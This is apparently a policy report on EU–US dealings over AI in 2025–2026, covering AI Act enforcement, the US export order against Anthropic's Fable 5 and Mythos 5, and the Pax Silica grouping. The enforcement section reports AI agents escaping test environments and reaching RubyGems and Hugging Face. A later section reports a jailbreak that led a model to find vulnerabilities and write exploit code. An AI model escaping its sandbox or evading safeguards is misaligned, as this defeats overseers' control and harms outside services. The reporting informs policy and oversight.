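The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also gave companies a clearer legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and enlarged the AI Office's role. The office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms. Many of these systems belong to American companies. Because the amendments gave the Commission more direct control over them, it is unlikely that Brussels rewrote the law mainly to please Washington.

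### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had adopted procedural rules for evaluating models, including rules on how its evaluators would get access to them, according to Sorainen (2026).

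In late August, the AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen said that some developers received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*). She later told the act's scientific panel that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. One was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape, Constantin reported.

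That question had become urgent after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

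By early December the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

One obstacle is the unresolved dispute over whether the act covers models still in testing. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission says the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. The Commission's reading suits AI risk better, since an agent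 that escapes from a test can do damage before release, but the courts may not accept it.

The duty to report incidents has already run into problems. In May 2026 OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If so, Brussels may learn less about failures in American models than the law seems intended to ensure.

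The AI Office is also short of people. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026. The campaign group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but that the Commission must give it "political backing, resources, and technical expertise".

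### Did Washington cause the delay?

The case that American pressure influenced the Commission rests partly on timing. In April 2025 the American letter asked for a pause. On 4 July the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out any postponement, specifically including the high-risk rules due in August 2026: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Seven months after the letter, the Commission proposed a partial pause.

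Some direct evidence also comes from a Financial Times report of 7 November 2025 on a leaked draft of the omnibus. A senior EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over adjustments to the AI Act and other digital laws. This shows that the two sides discussed the changes, but not that Washington chose them.

But Brussels had strong European reasons to postpone the high-risk rules. The standards bodies were late with the technical standards that set out how companies can meet these rules. A medical device manufacturer would have had to redesign its products without knowing what counted as compliance. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the rules were delayed partly so that standards and guidelines could be ready first. Virkkunen had said in June 2025 that Brussels should not rule out postponing parts of the act if the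 standards were not ready.

European companies also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had strengthened the case for such demands in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, where he argued that complex regulation was holding back technology companies. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules specifically, and the Commission proposed such a pause two months later.

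The Commission's choice of which rules to postpone is more telling than its timing. The Mission's letter mainly attacked the code for general-purpose models, which falls most heavily on American developers. The Commission kept that code and the duties behind it, but delayed rules that also bind European banks, employers and manufacturers. European lobbying and missing standards are enough to explain that choice. American pressure probably made the delay easier to propose, but the evidence does not show that it was decisive.

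There is a better case that Americans influenced the wording of the code, though here the influence came from companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and "weakened the rules around advanced AI", Euronews reported. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) similarly wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American firms privileged access. The Commission replied that all participants had an equal opportunity to take part. The first of these objections to a weaker text was the lawmakers' letter of March 2025, sent before the US Mission wrote to Brussels.

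### An irritant removed or a position abandoned?

Supporters of the delay can argue that it helps Europe diplomatically. A simpler law gives American officials fewer grievances and lets the AI Office concentrate on the few models that could do severe harm. The omnibus fits this argument quite well, because it postponed rules on hiring software but did not change those on loss of control.

However, the Commission's proposal to ease the AI Act failed to calm Washington. Lutnick made his offer on steel tariffs only five days after the Commission published the proposal, which did nothing to settle Washington's quarrel with the DMA and the DSA.

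Critics of the delay say that each concession invites another. Ribera, the competition commissioner, insisted in early 2025 that the EU "cannot transact on human rights" or on democracy and values to placate the United States, according to Fortune (2025). The critics' best evidence is Regnier's statement of July 2025, a public commitment that the Commission abandoned within five months. The Chinese government would see that the EU can postpone a deadline in its own law, whether Airbus or the White House was responsible.

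The critics are right about the high-risk rules, but they overstate their case if they mean the whole AI Act. The US government and a large group of European companies both wanted the EU to pause the duties closest to AI risk, but it did not.

### American rules that resemble the code

Despite American opposition to the code, California and New York have adopted similar rules. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York enacted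 a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

California's law is narrower than the EU code. It covers catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but not manipulation or fundamental rights. It does not require outside evaluation, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act. It is clearer than the European law on one point, because it expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

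The largest developers had adopted similar practices before either law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks linking dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond anything in the code and called for a pause in AI development so that safety research could catch up. Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. When journalists asked the Commission about it, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reported.

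Europe and America therefore differ less on how to manage dangerous models than the quarrel between Brussels and Washington suggests. But the state laws do not represent federal policy. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so his administration was resisting such rules at home as well as in Europe. In Congress, the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, though Trump could veto it. The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

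### The four tests

The letter of April 2025 is modest evidence that Brussels still has access to Washington. The US objected to the code but also offered technical experts, which suggests it thought Brussels was worth persuading. MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reports that a leading AI scientist urged the drafters to treat the letter as suggestions for improvement. However, the US Mission also wrote to national governments, which gave it a way to put pressure on Brussels through them.

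This dispute came closer to AI risk than those over speech and tariffs, because the code is about dangerous models. But the reported American objections concerned the burden on developers. The two governments were arguing about what a European rule would cost American companies, not discussing what either would do if a model escaped control.

The AI Act gives Brussels its own reason to talk to Chinese developers. The first requests for information went to companies in Asia as well as America, and there is no public sign that Washington objected. But the act gives the AI Office no mandate to negotiate with the companies' governments.

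Brussels has a mixed record on reliability. It kept the part of the law that a broker on AI risk would need, but gave way on a part it had publicly promised to keep. The harder decision is whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, two of America's most important companies, while the steel tariff is still at 50%. If the Commission delays for the sake of trade talks, as it did with the Google fine of September 2025, Beijing will have reason to doubt that the duties on dangerous models are better protected from trade pressure than the rest of European digital law.

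## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models and the European response

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two advanced models, apparently because officials feared that people would use them for cyberattacks. The EU had never done this to an American company under the AI Act. Europeans lost access overnight and had to ask the US government to restore it.

### What the Commerce Department ordered

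Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

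Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the general public and blocked many requests related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme, could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

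Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. He told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce fairly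 often sends private letters of this kind to companies that sell chipmaking equipment to China, but the department had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

The order also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, which was new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over such access. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

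### How serious was the danger?

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model's safeguards fail. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the order denied Europeans something they could still get from a Chinese developer. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that had raised the alarm as misleading.

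The administration blamed Anthropic's response more than the flaw. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official said the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that officials told Politico they had imposed the controls as "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. The best case for the order is that a government told that people can turn a widely available model into a hacking tool may not have weeks to verify the report, and that officials had asked Anthropic to cooperate before they compelled it.

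They acted with very few checks, though. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that other government agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted the law to set out a "transparent, fair, clear" process for doing so. The AI Act comes closer to that than an unpublished letter does, although the AI Office could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models in June.

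### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote in his letter that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

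Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers saw little case for a worldwide ban.

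In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models and work with the government on how it releases future ones. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). European users therefore got Fable 5 back on terms that Washington had agreed with Anthropic and could withdraw without asking Brussels. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the reversal as part of "recurring flip-flopping" in American policy.

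### European access to Mythos

Europeans had been trying to get access to Mythos since April, when Anthropic unveiled the first version to a select group. The model can find security holes, which makes it valuable to European banks, hospitals and power companies that have many to fix. But Anthropic said it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, and Washington had reportedly blocked some of its attempts to widen the group, according to Quartz (2026).

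Some of the delay came from Anthropic and the EU rather than Washington. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. But OpenAI wrote to the Commission to offer access to its own new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials then went to San Francisco, and after a meeting on 29 May Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. The EU first had to set up secure arrangements for using the model, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported.

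Press accounts disagree, but ENISA almost certainly had only an offer of access to Mythos when the American order came. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* describes the agency as the first EU body to receive access, at the start of June. However, an ENISA official confirmed that it had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

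ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, for defensive purposes only, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The British AI Security Institute, which had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model, reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The order accounts for less than three weeks of ENISA's wait. The EU and Anthropic spent much of the rest arguing over the nature and scope of the access.

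### What European leaders said

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded on Sunday 14 June, calling the security of powerful models "a shared challenge" and saying that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He objected to Washington basing the restrictions on nationality, but did not dispute that the models raised serious concerns.

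The next day Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain "a trusted partner". Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that she also said the episode showed Europe needed to depend less on foreign technology. The two messages are slightly in tension, since Brussels was asking Washington for American models while saying it wanted to need them less, but both are sensible for a government that has just lost access to a tool it cannot yet build.

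Many French politicians were angrier. Christakis records that the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", while Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a "kill switch" and proof that Washington could turn off Europe's digital services.

The G7 (seven large industrial democracies, with the EU also taking part) met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At a lunch with the leaders and AI executives, von der Leyen said the United States and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Five days after Washington had cut off European users, she also praised American moves to make AI companies act responsibly. "We test planes before flying them," she said, according to Reuters, and suggested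 the two sides could lead on AI as they do on aviation safety.

Von der Leyen cleverly treated the order as common ground. She did not point out that the administration had contradicted itself by withdrawing a model for being dangerous after dismissing European worries about dangerous models for more than a year. President Macron was blunter, calling it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger of such models but describing their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday.

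Macron also led the practical discussion. He wanted a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use the most advanced American models, and he raised it with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. The leaders discussed the idea but agreed to something more modest in their joint statement, asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

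### Whether Washington consulted Brussels

Washington does not seem to have warned Brussels. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the suspension as coming "without prior notice", and Christakis criticises Washington for neither consulting nor notifying its allies. This fits the Commission's first statements, which show that it was still working out the consequences for European users two days after the order. Lutnick had also not put the order through a review within the US government, so he is unlikely to have consulted a foreign one.

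In an interview reported on 25 June, Virkkunen said that the EU had raised the ban during a senior policymaker's trip to Washington that week. "I have also addressed that myself with the Trump administration," she added, according to PYMNTS. She did not say which officials she had spoken to or mention any result.

These talks probably did not change the decision. Trump had already softened by 19 June, when he said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a threat to national security, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). He had met Amodei at Evian two days before. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, and Commerce cited Anthropic's promises and a new assessment of the risk when it lifted the controls. European pressure may have added to the wish to end the affair,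 but Anthropic's new classifier and its deal with Commerce are enough to explain the outcome.

The talks may have led to a new technology dialogue between the US and the EU. By 1 July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle how often the two sides would meet, at what level and on which subjects. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the dialogue would probably cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. The US had offered the EU an AI partnership in late June, so the dialogue may have resulted more from that offer than from the dispute over Anthropic.

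### Technical contact since 2025

If American and European specialists had tested these models together, Brussels might have known about the jailbreak before the order. CAISI and the AI Office had a channel for such work, because CAISI's predecessor had opened a technical dialogue with the office in 2024 and both bodies belong to the international network of AI institutes. In April 2025 the US Mission in Brussels also offered technical experts to help with the code of practice.

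The Fable launch shows that American and British agencies worked more closely with Anthropic than EU bodies did. Anthropic named the US government and the British AI Security Institute among those that spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before release, but it named no EU body. CAISI tested the safeguards when Anthropic repaired them. Anthropic then promised American agencies early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and advance copies of its reports on malicious use. It made no matching promise to the AI Office, though it hoped that its work with the US government would offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination".

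The AI Office did have its own source of information, because Anthropic had signed the code of practice, under which a developer sends the office a report on a model before releasing it in the EU. The office may therefore have known a good deal about Fable 5, but reading a developer's report is a poor substitute for spending hours attacking the model.

After the AI security incidents of summer 2026, the AI Office likewise used European law to get information about American models directly from the companies. CAISI and the AI Office could also have exchanged findings, or tested models together through the network, without announcing it. But in July the EU was still negotiating the level and frequency of a dialogue on frontier models, which suggests that existing contacts were not enough for either side.

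Brussels is trying to become a more useful technical partner. Techzine reported that the Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for European access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Britain's experience suggests that testing capacity helps, since its institute tested models that the EU was still asking to access.

### Contempt for Brussels, or indifference to every ally?

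Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". He thought the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the US uses its AI as a weapon against its allies. EU officials had reason to suspect something like this after the visa bans and the steel tariff.

However, Washington treated Britain no better. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that Downing Street spent days lobbying for an exemption and that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Britain has no AI Act and its own institute had helped to test the model, so it would have been an easy country to exempt if hostility to EU regulation had driven the order.

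Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that the order was not aimed at foreigners. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When that failed, they turned to export controls, which work by nationality, because no other law let them act so quickly. He adds that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act if they had received such a warning.

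Christakis is convincing about the motive but makes the choice of wording sound more automatic than it was. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and Commerce decided to apply it to Canadians and Danes as well. Christakis quotes a former American official who found it "absurd" that Washington would sell advanced AI chips to China while stopping Canadians from using a model inside the United States. Lutnick could have exempted allies by adding one sentence, although this might not have kept the models running in Europe, since Anthropic could not check nationality.

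The evidence points more to indifference than to contempt. Neither the reported text of the order nor officials' explanations of it refer to European law. But indifference may be harder for a would-be broker to overcome. Brussels could in principle end a quarrel over its laws by changing them, whereas no obvious concession would have made Lutnick call Virkkunen before he signed the letter.

### The four tests

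Brussels had access to Washington only after the decision. Virkkunen could complain to the administration and von der Leyen could appeal to Trump over lunch, but both were asking for the return of something already lost. Macron, a national leader hosting the summit, was at least as prominent in those talks as the Commission. A broker has to hear about a crisis early enough to carry messages while the two rivals are still deciding what to do.

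Washington and Brussels discussed the danger of an AI model at the highest level, which they had not done during the disputes over speech and tariffs. But the Europeans mostly wanted to know when they could use the models again. They discussed misuse by hackers, the kind of danger that Vance had conceded in Paris, and there is no sign that they discussed loss of control. The planned dialogue on frontier models could go further.

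Washington attached no condition about China to European access, but it based the order partly on the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would obtain the models. It can also reimpose the controls at any time. If access depends on being a "trusted partner", the Commission has a new reason to be careful about what it discusses with Beijing, particularly now that ENISA works with a model that Washington regards as sensitive. Nobody has threatened to cut off Brussels's access over such discussions, but Chinese officials could reasonably wonder how freely Brussels can speak.

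Brussels did well on reliability. It badly wanted the models, but Regnier repeated that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" when he described the planned dialogue, according to Axios. On 2 August, while ENISA was still waiting for Mythos, the Commission began enforcing the AI Act's duties on Anthropic and other developers.

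## Pax Silica and the American offer of an AI partnership

In June 2026, while Europeans were locked out of Anthropic's newest models, Washington was also recruiting the EU as a partner on AI. On 23 June the EU joined Pax Silica, a non-binding, US-led grouping of countries on AI supply chains. The same week, Washington offered the EU a partnership on AI regulation, research and exports. Both steps suggest that Washington had not given up on Brussels. By August, however, the State Department had drafted a letter warning its partners not to join China's AI grouping as well. Such pressure is a greater threat than tariffs to the EU's chances of acting as a broker.

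### What members sign up to

Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") is a State Department project. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025, and the EU attended as a guest. Eleven days later, the State Department barred a former European commissioner from entering the United States.

The founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, is a list of intentions. Members want to work together on everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". The declaration includes no budget, deadline or means of enforcement.

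In a few more pointed passages of the declaration, members say they "understand the importance" of coordinating how they keep sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern". They intend to act against unfair trade practices by third countries and to build data networks free from the control of countries of concern. The declaration does not name China, but NE Global describes balancing Chinese influence over minerals and chips as a central purpose.

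The version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government website is softer than the original. It leaves out a tribute to President Trump and all mention of "countries of concern". Members would reduce "excessive" dependencies instead of "coercive" ones, and would cooperate on enforcement instead of coordinating it. It is unclear which version the EU signed. The difference matters for the EU's chances as a broker, because the original comes much closer to a promise to side with Washington against Beijing.

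Neither version covers much about AI risk. Both describe trustworthy AI systems as essential to security, but they contain nothing about testing models, reporting incidents or keeping AI under human control.

### Why Brussels joined

The Commission's main reason for joining was access to chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, dominate the design of advanced AI chips, and Trump had threatened in August 2025 to restrict their export to countries with digital taxes and platform laws. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission told national governments that that month's EU-US trade statement already guaranteed the EU's access to advanced chips, but it would now ask Washington to confirm that no export restrictions applied. Under the same trade deal, the EU was to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

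The Commission also wanted to stop Washington from dealing with European governments one at a time. Sweden and Finland had already joined on their own, and some governments feared that the United States might try to divide the EU. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reported that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join as a bloc for that reason. The group badly needs the Netherlands because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for chipmaking machines.

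France was the main opponent. On 27 March ambassadors failed to give the Commission a mandate to negotiate, and France would have voted against one, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. However, Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27* counts seven governments with reservations that day. French critics described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, and saw a contradiction in joining a supply chain organised by Washington while telling Europeans to depend less on American technology.

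Supporters answered that Europe does not make enough advanced chips to manage alone and would do better to shape the rules from inside. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* calls this argument "the realistic version of sovereignty". Supporters are right about the chips, but Europe's ability to shape the rules of a group that Washington founded and chairs is more doubtful, although ASML gives it some bargaining power.

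The Commission won the sceptics over by assuring governments that the declaration was not legally binding and left intact the EU's regulatory autonomy and its rules on export controls and foreign investment. It also promised to seek the Council's guidance on future meetings and on any substantive change to the initiative. Ambassadors approved the plan on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Commission was due to present its "tech sovereignty" package the same day.

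A senior Commission official flew to the United States and signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June, a spokesperson confirmed in Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The European Commission presented the signature as a contribution to tech sovereignty in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), arguing that cooperation makes European technology more competitive. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) complains that the EU joined without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. The complaint about the process is reasonable, but "binding" is a strong word for the declaration.

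### How little each side promised

Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, thinks joining commits Europe to little. The wording of the declaration and the group's early record support him. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, is sympathetic to the project and considers it the best-placed group of its kind for maintaining American technological leadership. Yet after the June summit he found "few tangible outcomes to date", including a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up trusted cargo through Panama.

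Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that Washington can immediately withdraw the access to American models that Europe is offered in return. Europeans had just learned this from the order on Anthropic's models, which was issued 11 days before the EU signed and was still in force at the signing. The declaration does not protect against a repeat, because members promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners".

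Leicht and Ó hÉigeartaigh are both right, because a non-binding text leaves Brussels free to enforce the AI Act and Washington free to cut Brussels off. When The National asked about the Anthropic order for *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive" and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding".

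### The one-page partnership

On 25 June American media reported that Washington had also offered the EU a joint declaration on AI. According to 李's account of those reports in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, the draft was one page long. It had three aims: "pro-innovation" regulation, cooperation on developing and exporting AI technology, and joint action to encourage investment. EU ambassadors were briefed on it that week. Some governments worried that Washington would use the partnership to promote its own AI products.

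The passages 李 quotes are nearly identical to a text that the United States was offering to a much larger group. At the second Pax Silica summit, on 25 and 26 June, 35 "countries and regions" signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026). So the offer to Brussels was probably a version of this statement rather than a special arrangement for Europe.

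It is less clear whether the EU signed. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) says all members of Pax Silica did, which would include the EU. But it says Pax Silica had 35 members, when it had 24 member countries, so it may have confused the two lists. The Commission's notice of 25 June mentions only the Pax Silica declaration. There is no sign of a separate declaration between the United States and the EU.

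Signing would not have obliged Brussels to change any law. Signatories to the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published in full by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" that lets companies test and deploy "secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The Commission could plausibly say that the AI Act does this. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations", but the statement draws no such contrast.

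Helberg did draw it when he told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". An American official who later wanted to attack the AI Act could quote the statement along with Helberg's interpretation of it, much as Washington has used the EU's promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers".

The passage on exports is more awkward for a broker. Signatories plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and software needed to run AI. Europe supplies some of these, but the leading models and chips are mostly American, which explains the governments' worry about whose products they would be promoting. Under the plan, the EU would also join one of the two rivals in selling AI to countries where Chinese companies sell the alternative.

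### The draft letter on China's framework

In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, China's counterpart to the American group Pax Silica. Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica in June, also joined the Chinese organization. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and its membership in both groups alarmed the US government.

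On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to choose. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft calls signing the Pax Silica declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Neither the draft nor the declaration names China.

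The department addressed the draft to the 35 signatories of the June joint statement. These included the EU, if it signed, and almost certainly several of its member states, among them Germany and the Netherlands, which had joined Pax Silica in their own right.

There is no public evidence that Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when it would be sent or whether the wording would change first. The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". There is no public European reply either, which is understandable if Brussels never received the letter.

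An American official defended the reasoning behind it. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the official as finding it "difficult to see" how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative built around "a competing vision for AI". This argument is serious because Pax Silica is supposed to lead to joint investments and coordinated export controls, and members will not speak frankly about planned controls on China with a government that also belongs to China's organisation.

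Nobody agreed to exclusivity, which weakens the argument. Neither version of the declaration forbids members to join other groups. Two months earlier, the Commission had told European governments that signing was non-binding and would not interfere with the EU's own decisions. If Washington can turn such a signature into a "commitment" by letter, the Commission's assurances were less reliable than it thought.

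### Why exclusivity matters more to a broker than tariffs

Vance's speech, the visa bans and the tariff threats all concerned how Brussels treated American companies and American speech. None of them depended on its dealings with China, so the Commission could put up with the insults and the steel duties and still send an envoy to Beijing.

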